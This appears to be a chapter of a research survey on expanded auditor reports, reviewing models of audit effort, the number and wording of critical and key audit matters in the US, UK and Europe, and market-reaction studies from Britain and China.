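Accuracy of the opinion = γq + (1 − γ)(1 − q)

If records are right 80% of the time, a high-quality audit with γ = 0.9 gives an opinion that is 74% accurate, and a low-quality audit with γ = 0.6 gives one that is 56% accurate. Suppose an investor's own research, which is right 70% of the time, predicts failure, but the auditor has issued a clean opinion. Leaving aside any damages she might win, she should follow the opinion after a high-quality audit and her own research after a low-quality one. Knowing the quality of the audit would not change her decision if her research and the opinion agreed.

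Chen and colleagues then compare two regimes. In one, investors learn the quality of every audit. In the other, they learn it only when the auditor qualifies its opinion, much as under the old pass/fail report. The auditor receives a fixed fee. If the auditor missed bad news in the records, and investors funded the project and lost their money, the auditor pays damages equal to a fraction α of the investment.

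Disclosure makes the auditor work harder only if the quality of the accounting records, q, is below a cutoff. The cutoff is 0.69 when damages are 80% of the investment and about 0.59 when they are 50%. Above the cutoff, investors use the opinion mainly to predict whether the project will succeed, and a low-quality audit scares some of them away. Those investors lose nothing and cannot sue, so low audit quality partly protects the auditor from the cost of its mistakes. Below the cutoff, investors value the opinion more as insurance. They are more willing to fund a project after a weak audit because they are more likely to collect damages if it fails, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid weak audits.

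The result depends on two assumptions: the auditor works only because it fears damages, and it owes damages only when investors rely on its opinion and lose. If the auditor also lost clients or fees after a low-quality audit was made public, it would have a reason to work hard however good the records were. The model also assumes that investors see true audit quality, which no rule requires an auditor to publish. Raising damages does not always solve the problem. In a simpler version of the model that lets damages vary, higher damages lead investors to rely too much on clean opinions because they expect compensation.

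Chan and Liu (2023), in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Disclosure on Audit Effort* (*The Accounting Review*), model CAMs directly. In their model, an auditor and an investor can each prevent a bad investment by finding a misstatement, the auditor by auditing and the investor by scrutinising the accounts. A CAM helps the investor judge the risk and infer how hard the auditor worked, and so decide how closely to check the accounts. But an investor who catches more errors makes fewer bad investments, which lowers the damages the auditor can expect to pay, so the auditor may do less work.

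Disclosure can also have the opposite effect, increasing audit effort and reducing the investor's scrutiny, when the auditor's liability is high and the CAM is an imprecise signal, according to the AAA's *Summary of Paper* on the model. Liu, one of the model's two authors, concludes in *New insights into critical audit matter disclosure* (2022), an article for her university, that CAMs are likely to make audit reports more accurate and investment more efficient mainly under these conditions. This is awkward for regulators, who wanted CAMs to be precise. As in the model by Chen and colleagues, the harm comes through liability, so it should be weaker where auditors care more about reputation or inspections than about lawsuits.

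Another working paper, *Less is More*, considers a company that wants a high share price and chooses how precise its reporting system will be before it hires an auditor. If the audit report reveals the risk in that system, investors give the reported figures less weight when the system is imprecise. The company then gains less by inflating those figures, and avoids the costs of doing so. It may therefore choose a less precise system, and the quality of its audited reports may fall even though investors receive more information.

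These models show that the discipline argument can fail even when everyone behaves rationally, though none of them proves that expanded reports do harm. They all assume that the disclosure contains real information, and auditors have several reasons to avoid providing any.

### Why auditors might write boilerplate

Legal risk may encourage auditors to keep their descriptions vague. After a company collapses, its investors' lawyers will read the audit report closely. If the auditor wrote that it had compared sales forecasts with signed contracts, they can ask which contracts and why it missed the false ones. "We evaluated management's assumptions" gives them less to question. The PCAOB accepted that statements about CAMs could become a basis for legal claims, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site. The threat may be smaller than auditors fear, since a CAM might serve as an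 implied disclaimer for the area it names, according to research described in the University of Texas at Austin's *New ‘Critical Audit Matters’ Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016). But an auditor could get that protection by naming the matter while keeping the description vague.

Auditors are not paid more for candor, and they must show the audit committee a draft of the report. One experimental paper cited in the PCAOB's analysis argued that auditors and management would negotiate the wording of CAMs. Frank wording could damage an auditor's relationship with people it has to work with next year. *The art of conversation* adds that some clients do not want aggressive auditing, which encourages audit firms to compete on cost instead of quality.

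Auditors tend to copy the usual paragraph for their industry because they are unlikely to be criticized for it. If nine competing retailers' reports describe inventory in the same mild terms, a blunt tenth report may make that retailer look the riskiest, even if its auditor was only more open. This discourages auditors from going first. Audit firms' standard methods and checklists reinforce the habit, as does a preference for known outcomes, which the PCAOB listed among the reasons auditors had volunteered so little.

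Another, more respectable reason for auditors to be vague is that managers can exploit what they learn about an audit. The PCAOB decided against requiring a materiality figure partly because publishing it might reduce the element of surprise. Matsuno models a similar problem in the private talks between auditor and manager. In his example, the right value of an asset lies somewhere between 1 and 9, and the auditor accepts any figure within 1 of it. A manager who hears that the right value is 5 will report 6. A manager who hears nothing will report 8, and the auditor will reject it three times out of four. The auditor does best by giving a range, which guides the manager without revealing exactly how far he can go. The model does not cover published reports, but a manager who read the auditor's exact acceptable range in one year's report could aim for the top of it in the next.

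The PCAOB argued, however, that specific reports could help an auditor stand out. Investors who notice which audit firms write useful reports can favor those firms when voting on the auditor's appointment, and a good reputation might win a firm more clients. Early British experience gave the argument some support. In the second year of the UK rule, one audit firm chose to state in most of its reports what it had found about the risks. An association of investment managers gave awards for the clearest and most innovative reports. Britain was also introducing mandatory rotation of auditors at the time, which gave firms an extra reason to advertise.

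Reputation probably influences auditors less than supporters of the idea hope, because audit committees choose auditors and investors usually only ratify the choice. The PCAOB conceded that a detailed description need not reflect a better audit. An auditor that persuaded management to correct every doubtful figure may have a dull report, while a weaker auditor with a talented writer could produce an impressive one. An auditor can also describe a company's best-known risk in specific, vivid detail without telling investors anything new.

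## What auditors write in practice

Most US audit reports that include critical audit matters have only one, and the average number has fallen every year since the rule took effect. British and European auditors name more matters, and some British auditors have also published what they found.

### How many matters US auditors report

Staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, counted 16,429 CAMs in 11,599 audit reports up to May 2022, an average of 1.42 per report (*Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements*, 2022). Large companies averaged 1.69 in the first year of the rule, 1.61 in the second and 1.43 in the third. Smaller companies, whose auditors started in December 2020, averaged 1.23 in the first year and 1.12 in the second. The last figure for each group covers an incomplete year, but it includes companies whose financial year ends in December, which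 are the majority.

Audit Analytics, a data business owned by the software company Ideagen, also counts CAMs. It groups companies and years differently from the PCAOB, so their averages do not match exactly. The table gives CAMs per audit report, taken from Audit Analytics' *Critical Audit Matters* (2024). The first three rows use the SEC's size categories, and "foreign" means a company based abroad that files reports in the United States.

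| Companies | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ("large accelerated filers") | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Medium ("accelerated filers") | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Smallest ("non-accelerated filers") | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| US | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Foreign | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| All | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

Over the same three years, the share of these reports with just one CAM rose from 61% to 73%. By 2024 it was 77%, and the average number of CAMs per report had fallen to 1.27, according to Ideagen's *Critical audit matters A five-year review*. In October 2026, Hood's Accounting Today article *Is one CAM per audit report enough?* reported a new analysis in which the average was still falling toward one.

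These averages exclude reports with no CAMs, so they can't fall below one, which makes the decline look smaller than it is. In 2020, auditors described 51 CAMs beyond the first in each report for every 100 reports with at least one. In 2024 they described 27, a fall of nearly half.

The share of all audit reports with at least one CAM rose from 62% in 2020 to 68% in 2024. The 2024 figure is from Ideagen's *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*. Among the largest companies, the share was 98% in 2022. CAMs are rare in reports on special purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that hold cash until they find a business to buy. Only 18 of 544 such reports contained one in 2022.

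### The usual subjects

Revenue from customer contracts was the most common CAM topic from 2020 to 2022, making up 13% of all CAMs. Acquisitions and goodwill followed at 9% each, then credit losses (a lender's estimate of the loans that customers will not repay) at 7%. By 2024, revenue had reached 17% and credit losses had moved to second place. These rankings depend on how finely the analyst divides the topics. When Audit Analytics grouped together all CAMs about the value of acquired businesses, goodwill, property and similar assets, it found that 33% of the 2022 reports with CAMs had at least one in this group, compared with 19% that had one about revenue.

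The European pattern is similar. *Interpretations and Compliance of Key Audit Matter Disclosures in European Firms* (Yeap, Elms and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,504 KAMs from 28 countries between 2016 and 2022, excluding those of financial companies and utilities. Long-lived assets such as goodwill and property accounted for 31% of the KAMs, revenue for 19%, and acquisitions and disposals for 11%.

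A company's industry is often enough to guess the topic of a CAM. Among US reports with CAMs, 52% of those on construction companies included one about revenue, 40% of those on financial companies included one about credit losses, and 40% of those on mining companies included one about mineral reserves. Topics are harder to guess for retailers, whose most common one, long-lived assets, appeared in only 17% of their reports.

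The topics auditors raise change with events. Goodwill CAMs fell from 736 in 2020, when the pandemic made forecasts very uncertain, to 487 in 2021. Acquisition CAMs rose from 495 to 745 over the same period, as the number of deals recovered. In Europe, KAMs about whether a company could stay in business peaked at 11% of the total in 2020.

Some of the most informative CAMs may be in 204 US reports from 2020 to 2022. Each report had a CAM about the company's ability to stay in business, but not the formal warning that auditors add when they have substantial doubt about it. Readers learned that the auditor had found the question hard before deciding against a warning, which the old pass/fail report would not have shown. Of 4,933 reports that did carry the warning, only 6% also had a CAM on the subject, perhaps because the doubt was often too obvious to require a difficult judgment.

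### What British auditors added

The UK regulator, the FRC, reviewed 153 reports from the first year of the British rule and 278 from the second, the latter covering nearly 80% of the 350 largest companies on London's main market. Its *Extended auditor's reports* (2016) records that the average number of risks in second-year reports ranged from 3.1 at KPMG to 4.4 at PwC, with little overall change from the first year. Many first-year reports included two risks that auditing standards presume in every audit: fraud in revenue and managers overriding controls. In the second year, auditors mostly replaced these with risks specific to the company. Goodwill and tax each appeared in 43% of reports, and revenue in 42%.

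The British figures are two or three times the American ones, but they come from large companies and were produced under a rule that required auditors to report the risks with the greatest effect on the audit, so the difference does not show that British auditors were more candid about the same matters.

Findings are a better test of frankness, because the 2013 rule did not require them. Only three first-year reports (2%) gave findings on individual risks. One KPMG partner wrote all three, including the report on the engine maker Rolls-Royce. In the second year, 56 reports (20%) gave findings, and PwC wrote 44 of them. KPMG had offered such reports to its clients, but few accepted. The audit firms told the FRC that companies had shown little interest in publishing findings and sometimes resisted it.

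PwC avoided a separate heading for findings because it did not want to seem to give "mini-opinions" on each risk. It put the results in the description of its work, where the FRC found them hard to pick out. Many of the results were also vague. For example, PwC called the amount of GlaxoSmithKline's tax provisions "acceptable" and the range of possible outcomes "broad", but gave no figures for the range. Investors told the FRC that they wanted more precision.

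Deloitte was much more precise in its report on the investment company Intermediate Capital Group. It disclosed that the company's valuations of some loan-backed securities had fallen outside a 5% tolerance, and that managers had then cut the value by £504,000. The FRC found that very few other auditors reported any errors.

Nearly all reports disclosed materiality, but often with little explanation. Every report in the second year gave the benchmark behind the figure, such as pre-tax profit, but only 45% gave a reason for choosing it. PwC explained its choice in 96% of its reports and Deloitte in 19%.

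A few auditors also published "performance materiality", a lower threshold that auditors use while testing so that small undetected errors do not add up to a material one. At the events company UBM, EY cut this threshold from 75% of overall materiality to 50% because UBM had installed a new financial system and made a large acquisition. A reader could infer that EY thought errors had become more likely. But because EY was the only large firm that routinely disclosed the figure, investors could not compare UBM with companies that had other auditors.

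Auditors also rarely explained what had changed. In a subsample of 110 reports, the FRC found 24 that explained changes in the areas of focus and 16 that explained a change in materiality or its benchmark.

### How to measure boilerplate

In an invented example, an auditor has tested the goodwill of a snack business. It could write:

> We evaluated management's significant assumptions about the discount rate and forecast growth. We involved our valuation specialists and tested the mathematical accuracy of the model.

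Or it could write:

> Management valued the snack business at £733 million, using a discount rate of 10%. Our specialists thought rates from 9.9% to 10.4% reasonable. At 10.4%, the business would be worth only £2 million more than its book value.

The first passage would fit almost any company with goodwill. The second tells readers how close the company came to a write-off.

To detect the difference across thousands of reports, researchers can measure how similar the texts are. One common method counts how often each word appears in two passages. If *a* and *b* are the counts for a given word, then:

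Similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

Identical passages score 1, and passages with no words in common score 0. If another company's auditor copied the generic passage but changed "forecast growth" to "future revenue", the two versions would score 33 ÷ 35, or 0.94. The generic and specific passages score only about 0.3 against each other, although they describe the same test.

Researchers can apply the same formula to one company's reports in successive years. High scores are harder to interpret here, because an honest description should not change much if neither the risk nor the tests have changed. Repetition is also partly deliberate. *Old Institutions, New Report* (Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms, 2023) reports that participants from three of the four largest audit firms said their firms expected each report to include at least one CAM likely to recur, so that the auditor would still have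 one to report the following year.

One way to measure specificity is to count names, dates and amounts. The specific passage has six figures in 38 words, and the generic one has none. But this method counts any number, even one copied from the company's own notes. The FRC instead relied on human readers, on the principle that a good description should let someone identify the company from the text alone. It judged 61% of risk descriptions specific in the first year and 87% in the second, and acknowledged that the judgment was subjective.

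Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The Gunning Fog index, which Yeap and colleagues used, is:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The generic passage scores 17.8, roughly postgraduate level. The specific one scores 8.2 if each figure counts as one short word. But "We checked the model and it was fine" would score as more readable than either, so the index does not measure how informative a description is.

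Studies of later reports suggest that the early British progress did not last. Yeap and colleagues cite Seebeck (2024), who found that UK descriptions had become more standardised and less specific over time. They also cite Küster (2024), who studied a broader European sample and found slightly more company-specific information, but in longer and more standardised text. These results are compatible, since an auditor can add a company's figures to a paragraph that otherwise comes from a template.

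Yeap and colleagues compared key audit matters for the same companies from one year to the next, and the changes add up to about 94 extra words per matter between 2016 and 2022. Auditors also used more technical terms, but the Fog index, which measures reading difficulty, showed no steady trend.

The same study shows that formal compliance can reveal little. Nearly every KAM explained why the matter was significant and how the auditor had addressed it, which are the main requirements of ISA 701. Both passages about the snack business could meet the requirement to explain how the auditor addressed the matter.

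In the United States, some of the PCAOB's advisers have complained that CAM wording is sometimes generic (Ho, *PCAOB advisers say auditors may not be fully complying*). Interviews and questionnaires that Griffith and colleagues collected from 30 senior auditors at seven large firms help explain why. A senior manager typically wrote the first draft from the firm's template, and specialists at the firm's national office revised it, partly to keep it from standing out from CAMs on similar topics. One national-office partner said people sometimes made a CAM resemble a competitor's "when it's not directly on point". 90% of participants made it a priority to avoid facts that the company had not already published.

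### Why the US count is falling

Part of the decline in the average number of CAMs came from extending the rule to smaller companies, which tend to have fewer. But the average also fell within every size group, and it fell most among the largest companies.

Lower risk is also a poor explanation for the decline, although risk clearly affects which topics auditors choose. Most of the large companies' first reports with CAMs covered 2019, and most of their second reports covered 2020, when the pandemic made many estimates harder to judge. The average number of CAMs still fell from 1.69 to 1.61, and the number of KAMs per company in Europe barely changed in 2020. In December 2022, the PCAOB suggested that the pandemic, inflation and geopolitical instability might lead to more CAMs, and reminded auditors to report every matter that met the definition, but the average kept falling.

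The definition of a critical audit matter may be too narrow. Ideagen's *PCAOB continues the focus on critical audit matters* describes speculation that the word "especially" narrows it, because an auditor who finds revenue challenging in every audit may not consider it especially challenging in a particular one. Thomson Reuters' *Dissatisfied with critical audit matter disclosures advisers recommend changes to PCAOB* reports that the PCAOB's investor advisers have recommended a small revision to the staff guidance, concerning judgments made on a "relative basis within the specific audit". Judging each matter against the rest of the same audit would be more like the ranking in ISA 701.

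Still, an unchanged definition can more easily explain why the count is low than why it is falling, unless auditors have come to read it more strictly. The international definition lacks the US definition's word "especially", yet Yeap and colleagues found that the number of KAMs per company fell in 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022, and rose only in 2019. Foreign companies that file in the United States also have more CAMs than American ones, even though the same US definition applies to both. The foreign companies may be harder to audit or, as the PCAOB suggests, their auditors may be more used to selecting KAMs.

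Ideagen's accounting research manager suspects that auditors and managers are reluctant to publish details that might invite criticism or lawsuits. But Griffith and colleagues found that participants had few concerns about liability, and the median participant had not consulted a lawyer about CAMs. Still, a partner can follow a cautious template without consulting a lawyer. In its writing guide, one firm warned against the word "review" because readers might take it as a form of assurance. Legal caution is therefore clearer in the wording of CAMs than in the number reported. It could even increase that number, if auditors believe that naming a matter will protect them in court.

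The interviews provide much stronger evidence of imitation. Almost all participants (97%) wanted their CAMs to resemble other auditors', and firms circulated data on the average number per report. One partner started with about 60 possible matters, looked closely at about 15 and reported two. Another cut six candidates to two and said that two "felt about right" when the average was 1.85, but also thought the other four were less material or less difficult.

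Auditors were equally anxious not to report too few CAMs. Most participants (76%) considered it taboo to report none. One described an audit where the team thought none was justified but reported one anyway to "stay out of the crosshairs of the PCAOB". The PCAOB had encouraged this in 2019 by repeating in its guidance that it expected at least one CAM in most audits. Only ten companies received no CAMs in the first year.

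Copying the average can lower it, because auditors with long lists can cut them, while those with one CAM have little reason to add another. Suppose that six of ten reports have one CAM, three have two and one has five, for an average of 1.7. If the auditor with five cuts its list to two and the others do nothing, the average falls to 1.4. Reports with two CAMs then look long by comparison, and the process can continue until nearly every report has one. The narrowing gap between large and small companies fits this account. The largest companies had 0.23 more CAMs per report than the smallest in 2020 but only 0.07 more in 2022, although their audits were presumably still more complex.

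Learning could produce a similar pattern. Auditors may have reported too many matters at first and then become better at picking the important ones, which would be an improvement. The Audit Analytics average fell by 0.13 in 2021 but only 0.04 in 2022, which fits with most of the learning happening early. It is harder to see why auditors would still be learning in 2026, seven years after the rule began.

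Counts of critical audit matters (CAMs) in published reports cannot show whether auditors are learning or imitating each other, because both make reports more alike. The audit files might show this, since they record why each eligible matter did or did not become a CAM. If the auditor dropped a matter because it had become easier, the files should show less use of specialists or less senior staff time than the year before. If the auditor dropped it to match competitors, the work should be much the same as the year before.

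The PCAOB, whose inspectors can read these files, is studying why the average is falling at audit firms of all sizes. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* notes that inspectors have already found that some auditors did not analyse every matter eligible to be a CAM, so some CAMs may be missing from published reports.

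## Stock market and lending studies

Most studies of Britain, Hong Kong, France and the United States have found that share prices barely react when expanded audit reports come out. Some researchers have found heavier trading, especially in companies that few analysts follow, and one team found that British companies borrowed on easier terms. The findings differ partly because researchers compare different companies, examine different days and measure reactions differently.

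### Measuring a reaction

A share price can rise on the day an annual report comes out simply because the whole market rose. Researchers therefore estimate how the share usually moves with the market and subtract that from what happened:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the predicted return is 1.2%. If the share actually rose by 2%, its abnormal return was 0.8%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for three days, from the day before publication to the day after. A longer window would capture slower reactions to the report but also more unrelated news.

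Abnormal trading volume compares the days around publication with the same share's ordinary trading. One common version is:

Abnormal volume = ln(average daily volume around publication ÷ average daily volume on ordinary days)

The logarithm, ln, keeps a few days of frantic trading from dominating the average.

Abnormal returns reflect the average change in investors' beliefs, while trading volume reflects changes in individual investors' beliefs, according to *Research Insights—Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, an article from the International Federation of Accountants. If a key audit matter (KAM) about goodwill worries some investors and reassures others, they may trade heavily with each other without moving the price.

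To find out whether a new rule changed the reaction, researchers also need a group of companies outside the rule. They then compare the changes in the two groups:

Effect = (covered companies after − covered companies before) − (other companies after − other companies before)

Suppose the average size of the price move around publication rose from 2.0% to 2.3% at companies under the rule, and from 3.0% to 3.2% at the others. The estimated effect of the rule is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

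### How small an effect a study can detect

Share prices are noisy, so a study can easily miss a small reaction. Suppose three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, so about two-thirds fall between −3% and +3%. The average over 900 reports then has a standard error of 3% ÷ √900 = 0.1%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true average effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28%. A difference-in-differences estimate combines four averages, each with its own error. With 900 reports in each group and period, this doubles the standard error to 0.2% and the smallest reliably detectable effect to 0.56%.

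These numbers are small if every report moves the price a little. But suppose only one report in 20 contains a real surprise, and each surprise cuts the share price by 4%. The average effect is then 0.2%, which neither design would reliably detect, even though 45 of the 900 companies lost 4% of their market value.

Average returns can also hide investors' reactions, because a KAM might be bad news if it reveals a risk or good news if investors had feared something worse. If half of the surprises raise the price by 4% and half lower it by 4%, the average is zero however many reports researchers collect. They therefore also test whether prices moved more than usual in either direction.

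This solves the problem but makes small reactions hard to detect. If returns follow a bell curve, noise alone produces an average move of about 2.4% in this example. If every report also moved its company's share price by 1%, up in half the cases and down in the rest, the average would rise only to about 2.5%, because the reaction would often cancel part of the noise. A difference-in-differences study with 900 reports in each group and period would probably miss that increase. It could reliably detect the effect only if each report moved the price by at least about 1.6%.

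### Two British studies that found no reaction

Britain's 2013 rule applied to companies with a premium listing in London but not to those on the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), London's market for smaller companies. AIM companies adopted expanded reports only in 2017. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor’s report in the United Kingdom*, used AIM companies as a comparison group for the two years before the change and the two years after it, leaving out banks and other financial companies.

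The premium companies' audit reports grew from about one page to three and typically described four risks, one of which the audit committee's report had not mentioned. But Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant change in the size of the three-day price move or in trading volume around publication.

They also checked whether investors reacted more to some expanded reports than to others. In the main tests, reactions did not differ significantly for reports that were longer, listed more risks, included more risks that the audit committee had left out, or had higher materiality thresholds. The researchers also found no effect among premium companies whose shares had moved sharply on the day they announced their earnings, when investors were presumably paying attention. In one alternative test, price moves were smaller for the longest quarter of reports than for the rest. The researchers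 gave this little weight because trading volume did not confirm it and a few chance results are expected across dozens of tests.

The new rule did not significantly change audit fees either. IFAC reported that estimates in an earlier version of the study ranged from no change to an increase of nearly 4%, depending on the statistical model. Companies with long audit reports paid more for their audits, but the extra disclosure itself did not raise the fee.

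Gutierrez and colleagues also found no change in audit quality. Their main measure was discretionary accruals, the part of the gap between profit and cash flow that a company's sales, assets and profitability do not explain. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers have manipulated profit and the auditor has let them. The researchers acknowledged that all their measures of audit quality were indirect.

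Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, tried to explain the lack of reaction. They studied the risks of material misstatement that auditors named in the first two years of the British rule. Companies with more of these risks did not have significantly different returns in the three days around publication. The researchers calculated that their sample could detect a price change of 0.187% for each additional risk, or an increase of 0.136 percentage points in the size of the price move.

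They describe both effects as economically small. That description fits the 0.187%, but the 0.136 points could reflect a larger reaction. If returns were as noisy as in the invented example, each risk would have to move the price by about 1%, up or down, to raise the average by that much. The test is therefore better at ruling out large reactions in mixed directions than modest ones.

Lennox and colleagues considered three explanations: investors reacted slowly, the risks were irrelevant, or investors already knew about them. To test for a slow reaction, they compared returns over one, three, six and 12 months after publication with those of a broad index of British shares. They found no evidence of a slow reaction, but returns over a year are very noisy, so this test could miss a small delayed effect.

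To test relevance, they related each company's share price 30 days after its annual report to its accounts and the number of risks in its audit report. In simplified form:

Price = a + b × earnings + c × book value + d × risks + e × (earnings × risks) + f × (book value × risks)

Earnings and book value are measured per share. A negative *e* would mean that investors pay less for each pound of earnings when the auditor names more risks, as they might if those earnings were hard to measure. The results indicated that the risks captured uncertainty in the accounts. Companies whose auditors named more risks also tended to have lower operating cash flow in the following year, although their return on assets was no lower.

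But investors may have priced in those risks before the auditor wrote about them. To check, the researchers used characteristics such as a company's size and goodwill to predict how many risks its auditor would name, and treated any difference between the actual and predicted numbers as a surprise. The surprises had no significant relation to changes in share prices over the year.

The most direct evidence comes from Lennox and colleagues, who searched companies' earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and analyst call transcripts for the risks that auditors later named. The companies had already disclosed the vast majority of these risks, mostly in annual reports and earnings announcements. Even the risks not found in these documents produced no significant market reaction, although the sample was sufficient to detect a price fall of 0.3% for each new risk.

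Companies might have disclosed the risks early only because they expected the auditor to name them. This is unlikely for the first year, because the FRC issued the final rule less than four months before companies had to comply, and the search covered the previous year's documents.

A better objection is that a company may have mentioned a risk without revealing how much it worried the auditor. Investors who already knew about a £600 million goodwill balance could still learn something from the auditor's decision to single it out. The price tests suggest that they either learned little or did not think the information changed the company's value. *The art of conversation* gives a reason for the second possibility: a risk should lower a company's value only if the audit has not dealt with it adequately, and a clean opinion indicates that it has.

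### British studies that found a reaction

Reid (2015) reached the opposite conclusion about the same rule in a doctoral dissertation, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?* Reid compared 291 premium companies in their last year under the old rule and first year under the new one. Trading volume around the annual report, measured relative to ordinary days, rose by 13.7% under the new rule.

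Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell a share, also narrowed. Spreads tend to widen when traders fear dealing with someone better informed. Before the reform, spreads in the two days from publication were on average 0.138 percentage points wider than usual. Almost all of that widening, 0.126 points or about 1.3p on a £10 share, disappeared after the reform. Reid concluded that the reports had narrowed the gap in knowledge between investors.

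Three checks support that reading. The changes were significant only among companies followed by relatively few analysts, where the PCAOB had expected expanded reports to matter most. Nothing similar happened around the same companies' earnings announcements, which the reform had not altered. Volume also rose more, and spreads fell more, than at American companies in the same period.

Reid also used a Citigroup report that rated KPMG's new audit reports the most useful among the four largest firms and EY's the least. Trading increased more at KPMG's clients than at the other three firms' clients, though the evidence for this was weak, and it increased less at EY's clients. The differences in spreads were not significant.

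*Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful?* (2023) looks at how much British auditors wrote. Companies whose reports disclosed more about risks of material misstatement had higher company-specific risk, followed the market more strongly, and had a higher cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand. More disclosure about materiality was associated with lower levels of all three. The reports' contents were also related to trading volume, spreads, return volatility and how much analysts' forecasts differed.

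The researchers conclude that expanded reports are useful and have economic consequences. Auditors write more about riskier companies, which is good evidence that the reports are not pure boilerplate. The finding on risk is weaker evidence that investors learned anything, because a company with unpredictable earnings would have a long list of risks and a high cost of equity even if nobody read its audit report. The finding is consistent with Lennox and colleagues' conclusion that the risks were relevant but already known.

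Seebeck and Kaya (2023), in *The Power of Words*, used computational linguistics to examine the wording of British audit reports. Readability, specificity, visual aids and evaluative content all improved after the 2013 rule. Most of their measures had no detectable relation to investors' reactions, but more specific descriptions of key audit matters were associated with stronger reactions. They call this initial evidence.

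If this finding holds up, it would help explain why studies find no effect on average, because a few detailed reports could be informative even if many generic ones are not. But auditors may write most specifically when something unusual has happened at the company, and investors may be reacting to that event rather than to the report.

### Why the British studies disagree

The table compares three of the British designs.

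| | Gutierrez and colleagues | Lennox and colleagues | Reid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Two before the rule, two after | First two under the rule | One before, one after |
| Main comparison | Premium and AIM companies | Companies with more and fewer risks | The same companies before and after |
| Window | Three days | Three days, then up to 12 months | Two days |
| Publication dates | Stock exchange announcements | Stock exchange, company and financial websites | Bloomberg |
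| Main measures | Size of price move, volume | Price change, with or without its sign | Volume, spread |

The choice of comparison group matters most. A simple before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the audit report from that of anything else that changed, and 2013 was an unusual year in which the FTSE 250 index of medium-sized British companies gained 28.8%. Reid's comparison with American companies removes the effect of global events but not of British ones. AIM companies are better for removing British effects, but Reid could match only 42 premium companies with similar AIM companies. In that comparison, neither the volume result (p = 0.08) nor the spread result (p = 0.11) was significant at the usual 5% level.

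Audit committee reports changed at the same time as audit reports, so either change could explain Reid's results. The study by Gutierrez and colleagues has the same problem, because the AIM companies it used for comparison were exempt from both changes. But that study found no reaction, and the overlap strengthens this null result, since two new sources of information should have made a reaction easier to find.

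Publication dates are another possible source of error. Gutierrez and colleagues found that Bloomberg's dates for annual reports often matched the date of the earnings announcement, when prices and volume move for other reasons. Reid also used Bloomberg's dates, but every annual report in the sample came after the earnings announcement, on average by about 27 days. That rules out the most obvious errors, though some dates could still be wrong.

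Estimates of the change in trading volume also depend on how researchers handle extreme values. In Reid's sample, the average ratio of volume around the annual report to ordinary volume rose 43%, from 1.45 to 2.07. A few extreme cases accounted for much of that increase, so the estimate based on logarithms is only 13.7%.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether differences in samples and methods explained why their results differed from those in later papers by Reid and co-authors. They found no convincing evidence that these differences had affected their own conclusions about investors, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained. Investors may have paid special attention to the first expanded reports because they were new. Reid and co-authors studied only the first year, and adding a second would dilute such an effect. The null result still has better support for large British companies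 as a whole, because it rests on more years, a British comparison group and more careful dating.

### Other countries

Mainland China introduced KAMs in two stages, first for the 2016 accounts of companies also listed in Hong Kong, and a year later for other listed companies. Goh, Li and Wang (2019), in *Informativeness of the Expanded Audit Report*, studied 60 companies from the first group and 1,405 from the second between 2014 and 2018.

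The study found no significant change in the size of price moves. In one version of the test, the five-day move rose by 0.27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.21, so an increase of more than half a point remains possible. Trading volume rose significantly, and the increase was about three times as large at private companies as at state-owned ones, and about twice as large at small companies and those with few analysts as at others.

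Goh and colleagues also measured how closely each share followed the market and its industry after the report. Investors with little information about a company tend to trade its shares along with those of other companies. The proportion of a share's movement explained by the market and industry fell by 1.2 percentage points over 30 trading days and by 4.0 points over 90 days. Share prices also responded more strongly to unexpected earnings, which the researchers took as a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

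Chinese companies post the audit report separately from the annual report, so the researchers could count downloads of each. In a random sample of 200 companies, audit report downloads rose by about 6 percentage points relative to annual report downloads. The increase was between 2 and 3.5 points when measured against companies that did not change their reports that year. Some people were evidently opening the new reports, but the download counts do not show whether they learned anything.

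Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor’s Report*, used the same one-year gap but compared companies listed in Hong Kong with those in mainland China. They found no compelling evidence that KAMs gave investors new information. Differences in the KAMs, or in how much other information was available about a company, did not change that conclusion.

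*The art of conversation* suggests that the small number of dual-listed companies may partly explain why the Chinese studies disagree. Its author, Miguel Minutti-Meza, co-wrote the Hong Kong study and the British one by Gutierrez and colleagues, so he is not neutral, but the arithmetic supports him. If returns are as noisy as in the earlier example, the average for the 60 dual-listed companies has a standard error of about 0.4%, roughly four times that for 900 companies. The 60 are also much larger than most other mainland companies, although Goh and colleagues obtained similar results after matching companies on size and other characteristics.

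A more serious difficulty is that Chinese investors receive the audited accounts and the audit report together, whereas British companies usually announce their earnings weeks before the audit report appears. The Chinese trading results may therefore include reactions to the accounts. The comparison group removes this effect only if those reactions would have changed equally in both groups.

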